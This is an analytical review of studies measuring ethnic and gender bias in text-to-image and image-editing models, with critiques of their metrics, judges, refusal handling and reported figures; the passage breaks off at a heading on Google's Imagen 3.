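Some models draw a smaller share of White people. Wei and colleagues asked eight open models for a photorealistic portrait of "a person" and collected 1,000 faces from each. On average, FairFace labelled 49% of them White. Proteus, Nvidia's SANA and Kuaishou's Kolors drew White people more than 80% of the time, while Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT drew about 90% Asian people. About a fifth of the faces from Alibaba's Qwen-Image and from Wan2.1 were Black, but SANA drew no Black people.

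Four of the models were Western and four Chinese. To see whether origin mattered, Wei and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

$$JS(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when every image falls into one category. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no categories. For ethnicity, the divergence between the average distribution for Western models and the average for Chinese models was only 0.023. Pairs of individual models had an average divergence of 0.306 within the Western group and 0.464 within the Chinese group. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model's origin matters much less than the particular model.

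That may well be true, but averaging four models smooths out their extremes, so two averages will usually look more alike than two single models do. A fairer test would compare each Western model with each Chinese one. Four models on each side are also too few to support much of a claim about either country.

Writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English raised the share of White faces in Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 rather than making the people look more Chinese. In Kolors, the share of women fell from 46.2% with the English prompt to 0.3% with the Chinese one, although both prompts were gender-neutral.

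Counting ethnicity and gender separately can hide who is missing. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew 17.2% women and 13.9% Black people, and 97.4% of its faces were young. If these traits were independent, young Black women would make up

$$0.974 \times 0.172 \times 0.139 = 2.3\%$$

of the images. They made up 0.6%, so most of the Black people it drew were men.

Naming an emotion in the prompt can change the ethnic mix. When Wei and colleagues asked for "a disgusted person", the average share of White faces rose from 49.0% to 81.4%, and the share of Asian faces fell from 26.3% to 2.1%. The classifier FairFace recognizes White faces more often when they look disgusted (80%) than when they look happy (70%), but that would raise the White share only from 49% to about 56%, so most of the shift is probably real.

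### Objects made for nobody in particular

A default might also affect pictures with no people in them. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT Image 1, Imagen 4, Flux.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL for cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. For each object, one prompt named only the object, as in "car, one product only, no people". Nine others added an owner from one of three age groups, two genders or four ethnicities, such as "for women" or "for Black people". Each model made 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000 images.

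GPT-4o then labelled eight attributes of each image, including the object's colour, the background colour and features specific to the object, such as a car's body type. For each group $g$, Choi and colleagues averaged the divergence from the unmarked prompt over the set of attributes $A$:

$$D(g) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} JS\!\left(P^{(a)}_{\text{unmarked}},\, P^{(a)}_g\right)$$

Among the ethnicities, objects "for White people" were closest to the objects generated from prompts that named no group, at a distance of 0.234. The distance was 0.269 for Asian people, 0.284 for Black people and 0.291 for Latino people. Across all nine groups, objects for middle-aged people were closest, at 0.222, and objects for elderly people were furthest, at 0.302. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' defaults over-represent White and middle-aged people.

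The labels seem sound. One of the researchers, who had no part in designing the labelling, checked 1,040 of them and agreed with 92.3%. Two other vision models gave similar distances on a subset of the images. The ranking is less reliable. In Qwen-Image, Asian owners were slightly closer to the default than White ones, and in Stable Diffusion XL the two were almost level. The paper calls the pattern "remarkably robust" across models and objects, but bases this on an average rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 would mean no relation.

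A larger difficulty is that a short distance has more than one possible explanation. Adding "for White people" changed the pictures less than adding "for Latinx people" did. The default objects may already have suited white owners, as Choi and colleagues suggest, or the models may have made little use of the phrase. If a model made no use of the words "for left-handed people", the distance would be near zero, but that would not show that its default cars were designed for left-handed people. Testing a few such irrelevant phrases would help to distinguish between the explanations.

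The models also took some of the added words literally. GPT Image 1 and Qwen-Image made every car "for White people" white, and Qwen-Image made every backpack "for Black people" black. GPT Image 1 printed slogans such as "Black is Beautiful" on cups. Imagen 4 and Flux.2 Pro drew menstrual cups when asked for a "cup for women". Such results change a group's distance from the default without showing whose taste the default reflects, so the study is weak evidence about an ethnic default.

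The study is better evidence of uniformity. In 852 of the 3,200 combinations of model, object, prompt and attribute, all 20 images had the same value for the attribute. Naming a group in the prompt doesn't explain all of this, since GPT Image 1 drew only sedans when asked for a car with no group named. When Choi and colleagues told three of the models to avoid stereotypical styles, the differences between groups shrank by 31% on average. But GPT Image 1 and Qwen-Image then drew more uniform objects within each group, while Flux.2 Pro drew more varied ones.

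### Editing a photograph

Photo editing gives a clearer baseline because the original picture shows what the person looks like. If a user asks to change someone's clothes or setting and doesn't mention ethnicity, the person's skin and features should stay the same.

Seo and colleagues tested this with 84 portraits from the FairFace collection, one for each combination of seven ethnic categories, two genders and six age bands. They wrote 20 instructions, such as presenting the person as a senior executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. They applied every instruction to every portrait with three image-editing models that have downloadable weights: Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2-dev, Stepfun's Step1X-Edit and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit. Two AI models then scored the resulting 5,040 pictures on five-point scales.

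By those scores, the editors lightened the person's skin in 62% to 71% of the pictures. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. Changes in apparent ethnicity were rarer but very uneven:

| Person in the original | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
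| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

In one example, a generator depicted a Black woman in her thirties as a chief executive. It lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed the texture of her hair.

The overall lightening rates are probably too high because the scoring rule averaged the two judges' scores and rounded up. If one judge saw no change (3) and the other saw slightly lighter skin (4), the picture counted as lightened. If one saw no change and the other saw slightly darker skin (2), it counted as unchanged. The judges' instructions also stated the ethnicity of the person in the original, which may have influenced what they noticed.

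Seo and colleagues paid 30 people to score 500 of these edits, with three raters for each picture. The raters saw much less lightening than the AI judges did, but their scores still differed between ethnic groups, particularly between White and non-White people. The evidence for unequal treatment is therefore stronger than the evidence for the headline rates.

Its cause is less certain. Each ethnic category contained only 12 photographs, and Seo and colleagues deliberately did not match the lighting across them. An editor that moves someone from a dim room into a bright office will lighten the face whatever the person's ethnicity. The 44% rate for White people suggests some general brightening. But brightening alone would not readily explain why apparent ethnicity changed so much more often for Black and Indian people than for White people.

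Seo and colleagues also tried a remedy on FLUX.2-dev. They added a description of the person's features, such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones", before each instruction. They report that the average score for ethnic change fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. These figures can't be right, because the seven reported falls average 0.87. The editor's average score before the remedy was 1.62 on a scale where 1 means no change, so it could fall by at most 0.62. The human raters saw fewer unwanted changes with the descriptions, so the remedy probably helps, but by an unknown amount. It also made the editor somewhat worse at carrying out the requested edit.

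Paid image-editing services may behave differently from these three editors. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that an open model, Flux-Dev, was worse at preserving the facial identity of people with darker skin. SeedEdit and Google's Nano Banana made the fewest unrequested changes overall.

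## Tests with occupations, places and surnames

Proxy prompts such as "a person from Baltimore" and "a person with the last name Kim" are convenient for testing because researchers can compare the pictures with US census figures on the ethnic mix of Baltimore and of people named Kim.

Early tests relied mostly on occupations. For *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated 30 images for each of 146 prompts. The same year, Bianchi and colleagues compared prompts that named no place with prompts that named America or Africa. Newer tests also use states, cities, counties and surnames.

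### Comparing the pictures with the US census

Mucher and colleagues tested three fast, inexpensive models: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell. They took 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames from census data, choosing those where each main US ethnic group is well represented. They ran every prompt 100 times on each model, producing 15,000 images per model. Each prompt asked for a plain ID-style portrait with a neutral expression, which makes faces easier to label.

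The three kinds of cue come from US anti-discrimination law. A bank that refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods may be discriminating by race even if its rules never mention race, and US courts and agencies accept such patterns as evidence.

After Gemini had labelled the images, Mucher and colleagues compared the ethnic mix for each prompt with the census figures for that place, job or surname. They measured the gap as the total variation distance:

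$$TVD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P(x)$ is group $x$'s share of the images and $Q(x)$ is its share in the census. The result is the fraction of images that would have to show someone from a different group for the two mixes to match. If a town is half White and half Black but 80% of the pictures show White people, the distance is 0.3. The averages were:

| Type of prompt | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
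|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

With 100 images, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.07 for a mix like that of the whole US population, so all three models really did differ from the census. Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast effectively tied, because their distances varied so much between prompts that another set of 150 prompts could easily have put either one ahead.

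The distance doesn't show which groups a model draws too often. Stable Diffusion drew too many Asian people for prompts such as "a CEO" and "an actor", but too few for "a nail technician". It often drew too few White people, while Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast drew too many.

All three models drew too few Black people, and Imagen 4 Fast drew the fewest. Gemini labelled 172 of Imagen's 15,000 images Black, or 1.1%, even though some of the places and surnames were chosen because they are common among Black Americans. Imagen's share of Black people was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. Labelling errors can't plausibly explain this. If 12% of the people had looked Black, Gemini would have missed about nine in ten of them, and its labels agreed with the human coders far too well for that.

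The models matched the census much more closely for some surnames than for others. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", every model came within 0.1 of the census. For "Charles", a surname with a higher proportion of Black people, the models drew too few. A likely reason is that "Kim" is clearly associated with one country of origin, whereas many Black Americans have English surnames that white Americans also have. A model that follows only the strongest association with such a surname would draw a white person almost every time.

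The results for Hispanic people are less certain because Gemini tended to apply that label too often. Imagen 4 Fast appeared to generate too many Hispanic people for place prompts, but this could be partly a labelling error. Stable Diffusion generated too few for all three kinds of prompt, and that finding is more reliable because overcounting would have made the shortage look smaller.

The three models are also the cheap versions in their families, so the results may not hold for the more expensive ones. The ranking depends on which population the models are compared with. Stable Diffusion's many Asian faces put it furthest from the US census but would bring it closer to the world population. The University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, an online tool from the same project, lets anyone pay to run the 15,000-image test on other models hosted on Replicate.

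### Does the job matter more than the model?

Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, covered far more occupations. They wrote English and German prompts for 151 jobs, such as "A photo of the face of an accountant", and made four images per prompt with each of five models. FairFace then sorted the faces into four groups: White, Black, Asian and Indian. The models are older ones, but the differences between them were large:

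| Model | White, English prompts | White, German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 43.0% | 46.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 69.7% | 81.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 86.8% | 93.8% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91.5% | 88.2% |

The type of job made much less difference to ethnicity. Averaged over the models and both languages, the White share ran from 73% for service and hospitality jobs to 79% for construction and maintenance. These broad groups could hide differences between, say, surgeons and hospital porters. Gender depended much more on the job. With English prompts, women made up 14% of the faces in construction and maintenance and 72% in healthcare and social services.

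The White shares are probably somewhat too high, because the four categories don't include separate ones for Latino and Middle Eastern faces. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used separate categories for these two groups when labelling occupation images from four generations of Stable Diffusion, and together they made up 15% of the faces. About 59% of the faces were White, and that share rose slightly from the oldest version to the newest.

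Four of the five models drew more White people when the prompt was in German. The increase for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was 29 percentage points. The German set of prompts included extra versions with feminine and gender-neutral job titles, but these seem unlikely to explain a change that large. Prompts in German may make the models more likely to depict people in Germany. If so, this effect doesn't occur with every language, since Wei and colleagues found that three models drew more White people when the prompt was in Chinese.

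### Differences within a group

Mucher and colleagues checked whether a model draws similar faces for people of the same group, which counting how often a group appears doesn't show. They turned each face into an embedding and subtracted the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within a group. They reported that the generated faces of Black people were more alike than those of other groups in all three models.

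The darkest faces from Imagen 4 Fast were especially similar to each other, with an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for somewhat lighter faces. But there were only 40 of them, and they may have come from just a few prompts. Face-recognition software may also be worse at telling darker faces apart, and repeating the measurement on photographs of real people would help check this.

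*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Each prompt named an ethnicity or nationality, a sex and one of eight jobs, and none mentioned looks. Software trained on human ratings then scored how attractive each face was.

Both main scoring models gave White faces higher scores than Black and Nigerian ones in every system. In generated images, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.61 standard deviations on one model and 0.74 on the other. The models also scored White people higher in real photographs, but the gaps were 0.23 and 0.38, so a constant bias in the models can't explain the whole gap in generated images. The scores are only a rough guide, since their correlation with human ratings was about 0.5 to 0.6.

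The most useful result for test designers is that scores depend on the label used in the prompt. Faces from "Nigerian" prompts scored lower than those from "Black" prompts, as did faces from "Mexican" prompts compared with "Hispanic/Latino" and "Indian" compared with "South Asian". A model's pictures of a "Black doctor" therefore don't reliably show how it depicts a "Nigerian doctor".

### Stereotypes in everyday scenes

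Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *IMPLICIT-Bench*, which tests image generators with short scenes. They used a language model to turn each stereotype from two existing human-written collections, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, into a set of three prompts. In one set, one prompt is "A person dribbling a basketball on an outdoor court", the stereotyped version asks for a Black person, and the opposite version asks for a White person. The test has 1,831 such sets.

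Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model from Alibaba, served as the judge. For each image, the judge received a description of the stereotype and gave a score from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means that the image doesn't show the stereotype or contradicts it, 3 means that the stereotype is clearly visible, and 5 means that it is exaggerated. Dai and colleagues ran the open versions of the prompts three times on each of four generators:

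| Generator | Requests that returned an image | Images that matched the prompt | Average stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 3.49 |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 87.5% | 3.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 100% | 77.9% | 3.22 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 78.8% | 98.2% | 3.16 |

In one scene, a woman in a wedding dress stands beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. All four generators drew a white couple.

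Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 candidates and kept those for which Qwen-Image's pictures leaned toward the stereotype, so the high averages don't mean that these generators produce stereotypes in most everyday use. Qwen-Image's own average score rose from 1.62 to 3.39 with this selection. The selection also puts Qwen-Image at a disadvantage, because its pictures for some of the prompts leaned toward the stereotype only by chance. When the researchers generated new images for 300 of the selected sets, only 61% still leaned toward the stereotype.

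GPT Image 2 scored higher than Qwen-Image even though it was not used in the selection. The higher score may partly reflect how well GPT Image 2 follows instructions. An image that leaves out the basketball court can hardly show a stereotype about basketball, and more than a fifth of Stable Diffusion's images failed to match their prompts.

The score also doesn't measure ethnic mix. Only 494 of the 1,831 sets fall under race, and many of those name an ethnic group but test something else. In one, the prompt is "Eritrean people in a simple economic portrait" and the test is whether they look poor. A generator that drew Black basketball players and white bridal couples could get a high score even if its overall numbers of Black and white people were balanced.

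To check the AI judge, Qwen3-VL, twelve volunteers rated 300 of the images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their averages, but individual scores could still be far off. For a picture of someone driving a golf cart at a resort, the volunteers saw a strong racial stereotype (4.25 on average), while Qwen3-VL gave it 0. A second AI judge, InternVL3, gave scores about half as high on a smaller set of prompts. The same two generators scored highest, but Stable Diffusion and Nano Banana 2 swapped places.

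Naming the trait in the prompt didn't always override the default. Dai and colleagues examined scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's pictures showed the stereotype when the prompt left the trait open. In those scenes, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but 54% of requests for the opposite, and 31% of the pictures from the latter requests still showed the stereotype. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man every time for "a woman mover helping with relocation". Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had the same problem. These figures combine race with gender, occupation and other traits, so they don't show how often a request for a particular ethnicity fails.

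The scene also affects how people are depicted. In a separate check with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Dai and colleagues prompted for the same subjects in the original scene, in a different scene, or with no scene ("a photo of" the subject). The judge could recognise one of the two contrasting traits in 33% of the pictures with the original scene, 20% of those with a different scene and 25% of those with no scene. The trait that the pictures leaned towards often changed too. A model that draws a balanced mix of people in plain ID portraits may not do so when the prompt adds a basketball court or a golf cart.

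Prompt rewriting is difficult because a provider's rewriting model usually has no list of the stereotypes to avoid. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3-VL rewrite prompts to make the images less stereotyped, then gave the results a combined score out of 100 for low bias and faithfulness to the original prompt. When Qwen3-VL had no information about the stereotype, rewriting lowered Qwen-Image's score by 0.8 points, which is no real change. When the prompt rewriting included a description of the stereotype, the score rose by 8.6 points, although InternVL3's scores showed no clear gain.

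### Refusals as missing data

Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. The rate was 44.0% for race prompts, 29.9% for religion prompts and 19.0% for profession prompts. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 18 of nearly 5,500 requests.

Dai and colleagues attribute these refusals to prompts that ask for a description of a demographic group. Some of the prompts are also odd requests for a picture, such as "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook". When they tried race and religion prompts in the interactive version, Nano Banana 2 sometimes answered in text. It may therefore have taken the Persian prompt as a question, rather than refusing to draw Persian people. The refusal rate for a simple request like "a doctor" is probably much lower than 21.2%.

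Missing images matter because nobody knows what they would have shown. Suppose that a generator returns images for a share $c$ of requests, and that a share $s$ of those images show White people. If it had returned an image every time, the White share $S$ would lie somewhere in this range:

$$cs \;\le\; S \;\le\; cs + (1 - c)$$

The lower limit is the White share if none of the missing images would have shown a White person, and the upper limit is the share if all of them would have. With Nano Banana 2's coverage of 78.8%, if 60% of the returned images showed a White person, the share across all requests could be anywhere from 47% to 68%. For race prompts alone, where coverage was 56%, the range would be 34% to 78%. More runs of the same prompts wouldn't narrow these ranges if the generator kept refusing at the same rate.

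The same calculation works for average scores. Nano Banana 2's average of 3.16 could have been between 2.49 and 3.55 if no images were missing, so it could rank first or last among the four generators. The top of that range is unlikely because every missing image would need a score of 5. However, Nano Banana 2 would tie with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium if the missing images averaged only 3.42.

One remedy is to compare generators only on prompts that all of them accept, as Dai and colleagues did for 297 sets. Nano Banana 2 still had the lowest average from Qwen3-VL, at 2.87 compared with 3.11 for Stable Diffusion, but Stable Diffusion had the lowest from InternVL3. The comparison is fair for those prompts but omits any that a generator always refuses, which may be the most sensitive.

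The returned images are enough for a reader who wants to know what users see, as long as the report also gives the coverage. Someone comparing the underlying models needs the full range, to allow for the missing images.

### Men and women at work

Providers can be compared more broadly on gender, because more studies have measured it. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 13 commercial models for the AI-testing company Aymara in July and August 2025. Each of the 75 prompts described a person at work without indicating gender. A third were for jobs that people associate with men, a third for jobs they associate with women, and a third for jobs they don't strongly associate with either. Each model made one image per prompt.

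An AI judge decided whether each picture showed a man. A human checked 140 of the 965 images and agreed on 96% of them. Overall, 61% showed men, and the shares for individual models ranged from 46.7% to 73.3%. These are some of the results:

| Model | All jobs | Jobs associated with men | No strong association | Jobs associated with women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 73.3% | 100% | 96% | 24% |
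| xAI Grok 2 | 69.3% | 100% | 84% | 24% |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 69.3% | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| GPT Image 1 | 66.7% | 96% | 88% | 16% |
| Imagen 4 | 52.0% | 96% | 44% | 16% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 48.6% | 64% | 44% | 37.5% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 46.7% | 96% | 40% | 4% |

With only 75 images per model, small differences in these shares mean little. The overall share can also hide stereotyping. Runway's Gen-4 and Amazon's Nova Canvas both drew close to equal numbers of men and women overall. But Gen-4 drew men in 96% of the jobs associated with men and 4% of those associated with women, while Nova Canvas drew a mixture in all three groups.

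Amazon's Titan Image Generator v2 had one of the more balanced results, but it refused nine prompts, all for jobs associated with men. It drew men for 12 of the other 16 such jobs, or 75%. If it had answered all 25, that share could have been from 48% to 84%, and its overall share of men, 48.5%, could have been between 43% and 55%.

Contreras concludes that the models amplify job stereotypes, meaning that they exaggerate the differences that exist in the real workforce. The US labour figures in the same paper only partly support this:

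| Jobs | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with men | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 points |
| No strong association | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 points |
| Associated with women | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 points |

In jobs associated with women, the models drew a slightly higher share of men than the US workforce has, so they did not exaggerate stereotypes in both directions. The paper reports a difference of −5.61 points for these jobs and describes men as underrepresented, but the sign must be wrong. It lists a difference of −60.42 points for one of the jobs, which is impossible if the labour share is subtracted from the image share, because none of them has more than 47.25% men in the US workforce.

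The main pattern is therefore a shift toward men in all three groups of jobs, and it is largest in jobs with no strong association. The images also show some amplification, since the gap in the share of men between jobs associated with men and jobs associated with women was 64 points in the workforce and about 70 in the images. Gen-4 fits the claim of amplification better than most models because it drew a smaller share of men in jobs associated with women than the workforce has, but that result is based on 25 images.

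The labour figures are approximate. Contreras asked four language models to look up the share of men in each job and took the median of their answers. The answers for each job were fairly close, and global figures show the same shift toward men in every group, so errors in the baseline probably don't explain the shift.

### When the prompt asks for a "competent person"

A model can shift toward men in work scenes without drawing mostly men for other prompts. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, generated 1,344 portraits with DALL·E 3 (through Microsoft Bing), Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1. They preregistered the study, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. They collected the images in two rounds four weeks apart in March and April 2025 to reduce the chance that a brief change in one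 product would distort the results.

Of these images, 576 tested which gender the products choose. The prompts asked for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a warm person or a competent person, and the researchers labelled gender by eye. Each figure below is the share of women in 64 images:

| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 48.4% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
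| "warm person" | 45.3% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| "competent person" | 28.1% | 0% | 42.2% |

Weinmann and colleagues predicted that "person" would produce mostly men, but two of the three products drew mostly women. They also predicted that "warm" would increase the share of women, and it did not. Only "competent" had the expected effect, reducing the overall share of women from 73% to 23%. Stable Diffusion XL drew no women for that prompt, and even allowing for chance, its true share is unlikely to be above about 5%.

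Weinmann and colleagues suggest that the surplus of women might come from providers' attempts to correct bias, and mention OpenAI's efforts. This explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was the only product that drew men and women about equally for "person". They also suggest that the surplus might come from feminine associations of the words "color portrait". A test without those words could check this.

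Testing a model with only one kind of prompt can give a misleading picture of whom it depicts. Stable Diffusion XL drew women in seven out of eight portraits of "a person", but when Hammad and Sowah asked it for doctors and CEOs, it drew only men.

The article combines the two rounds of images instead of comparing them, so it doesn't show whether the products changed over the month. The researchers didn't count people by ethnicity, but they mention that people of colour were largely missing from almost every set of images, including those with close to equal numbers of men and women.

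## What providers have measured and published

Providers can test their own products in ways that outsiders can't, because they know which version of a model is running and which hidden instructions surround it, and can generate as many images as they like. Google in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 published some results from counting the people in their generators' images, but only OpenAI's figures cover ethnicity.

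### OpenAI's comparison of two models

In March 2025, OpenAI launched 4o image generation, the successor to DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. The system card addendum that OpenAI published with it compares the two models on underspecified prompts. Some prompts asked for one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and others for a group, such as three construction workers. An automated evaluation gave these shares:

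| Apparent ethnicity | Individuals, DALL·E 3 | Individuals, 4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the change was an increase in the number of Black people shown. East Asian people appeared less often, both alone and in groups, so the new model was not more diverse in every respect.

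Southeast Asian people are missing from all four columns. OpenAI cites the FairFace paper for its ethnic categories but doesn't name the software that applied the labels. If it was FairFace's own classifier, which recognised only 37.6% of Southeast Asian people in real photographs, it would have missed many of them. Even at that rate, a measured share that rounds to 0% implies a true share of at most about 1.3%.

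The share of people with light skin fell from 90% in DALL·E 3's images to 59% in 4o's. In 4o's images, 12% of people had dark skin, but the share with very dark skin was 0% for both models. Men made up 86% of the people in DALL·E 3's images and 79% in 4o's.

OpenAI concludes that 4o shows less bias than DALL·E 3 on all of its metrics, but this result depends on which DALL·E 3 setup it tested. According to a footnote, OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 as a tool used by a chat model. By then, ChatGPT had long since dropped the hidden rule that gave each person in an image a random descent.

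Outside tests of DALL·E 3 got very different results from OpenAI's. The White share in Klassert and colleagues' English-language images was less than half of OpenAI's 90%, and Hammad and Sowah's images showed mostly women, compared with 14% women in OpenAI's. The API added descents and genders to Hammad and Sowah's prompts, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Similar additions may also explain much of the difference in Klassert and colleagues' results.

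4o therefore drew a broader mix of people than the DALL·E 3 in OpenAI's test, but perhaps not than the DALL·E 3 of late 2023, when the rule was still in force. The missing rule can't fully explain the 86% share of men, because the uncorrected DALL·E 3 leaned toward women. Something else must also have contributed, such as the choice of prompts or the way ChatGPT rewrote them in 2025.

### Entropy and heterogeneous output

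OpenAI advises readers to rely less on these shares than on two other measures, which describe how much the pictures vary. One is Shannon entropy. For a trait with $K$ categories, where $p_k$ is the share of images in category $k$, the version that runs from 0 to 1 is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

One measure is 0 when every image falls into one category and 1 when all categories are equally common. The other measure is the frequency of heterogeneous outputs. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and counted the prompts that produced more than one value of a trait, such as at least one man and at least one woman.

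| Trait and type of prompt | Entropy, DALL·E 3 | Entropy, 4o | Heterogeneous prompts, DALL·E 3 | Heterogeneous prompts, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, individuals | 0.17 | 0.27 | 35% | 46% |
| Gender, groups | 0.82 | 0.95 | 95% | 100% |
| Race, individuals | 0.13 | 0.36 | 52% | 85% |
| Race, groups | 0.27 | 0.50 | 80% | 100% |
| Skin tone, individuals | 0.18 | 0.50 | 61% | 96% |
| Skin tone, groups | 0.26 | 0.61 | 89% | 100% |

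The entropy figures look wrong at first. 4o drew 79% men and 21% women, and the formula gives

$$-(0.79 \log_2 0.79 + 0.21 \log_2 0.21) = 0.74$$

but OpenAI reports 0.27. The likely reason is that OpenAI calculated entropy separately for each prompt and then took the average. Suppose that eight prompts out of ten always produce men and the other two always produce women. The pooled images are 80% men, with an entropy of 0.72, but every single prompt has an entropy of zero, and so does their average. OpenAI doesn't spell out its method, but something close to this must have happened, because a pooled calculation can't turn a 79:21 split into 0.27.

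Comparing the pooled entropy with the average entropy for individual prompts shows how far the prompt determines the trait. For gender, the average is 0.47, or almost two thirds, below the pooled figure. For race, the reported average is 0.36, about a third below the pooled entropy of 0.53 calculated from OpenAI's shares. So most of 4o's variation in gender came from some prompts producing men and others producing women, whereas most of its variation in race appeared among pictures from the same prompt.

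Together, the two measures imply that even when 4o varied the gender, one gender usually dominated. If 46% of the prompts for individuals produced both men and women, the other 54% had a gender entropy of zero. For the overall average to be 0.27, the mixed prompts must have averaged about 0.59, roughly the entropy of 17 images of one gender and three of the other.

Entropy depends on the number of categories, so the table's figures for gender and race are not comparable with each other. A prompt that produces equal numbers of White and Black people scores 1 if those are the only two categories, but 0.36 on a seven-category scale. Entropy also doesn't show which group is largest. A model that drew 90% White and 10% East Asian people would score the same as one that drew the reverse.

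The heterogeneity measure is easy to satisfy. If a prompt yields men with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ images include both genders is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Whether a prompt counts as heterogeneous depends partly on how many images are generated. A prompt that yields men 95% of the time would count as heterogeneous in 23% of runs of five images, 64% of runs of 20 and 99% of runs of 100.

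Labelling errors can make a set of images look more varied than it is. If a classifier mislabels one White face in 20, a prompt that produces only White people will look heterogeneous in 64% of runs of 20 images. With one error in 100, the figure is 18%. Labelling errors could therefore account for some of DALL·E 3's 52% for race. The increase to 85% for 4o is probably mostly real, because a classifier would be unlikely to label 19% of the people Black by mistake.

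The perfect scores for groups also partly reflect the number of people pictured. Twenty pictures of three people contain 60 people, and even if only 5% of them were women on average, 95% of such sets would include at least one woman. Entropy is a more useful measure for groups, and by that measure 4o's groups were close to balanced on gender (0.95) but much less so on race (0.50).

### The test for ahistorical images

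A generator could raise its entropy by varying everyone's ethnicity at random, including people whose ethnicity the prompt implies. OpenAI therefore ran a second test with prompts that imply demographic traits without stating them. Its two published examples are "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The people in the images had the expected traits 97% of the time with 4o and 92% of the time with DALL·E 3.

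A model that drew only White people would get the founding fathers right but score zero for entropy on race. Assigning ethnicities at random would raise the entropy score but produce inaccurate founding fathers. 4o improved on both tests, which suggests that it had become better at judging when variety fits the request.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of images, which OpenAI doesn't give. With 100 images per model, a gap between 92% and 97% could plausibly be due to chance, but with 500 it almost certainly would not be. OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning 4o scores too high for the test to show much further progress. A single score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. Drawing a Black founding father and drawing a white "stereotypical Indian person" both lower it but need different corrections.

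The method works only for prompts with one clearly expected answer. Nineteenth-century American whaling crews were often ethnically mixed, so a prompt for such a crew has no single correct result, and a model could depict it very inaccurately without affecting this score. The test also excludes prompts that specify a person's traits. If a user asks for a historically inaccurate person, OpenAI expects the model to draw one.

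### Google's figures for Imagen 3

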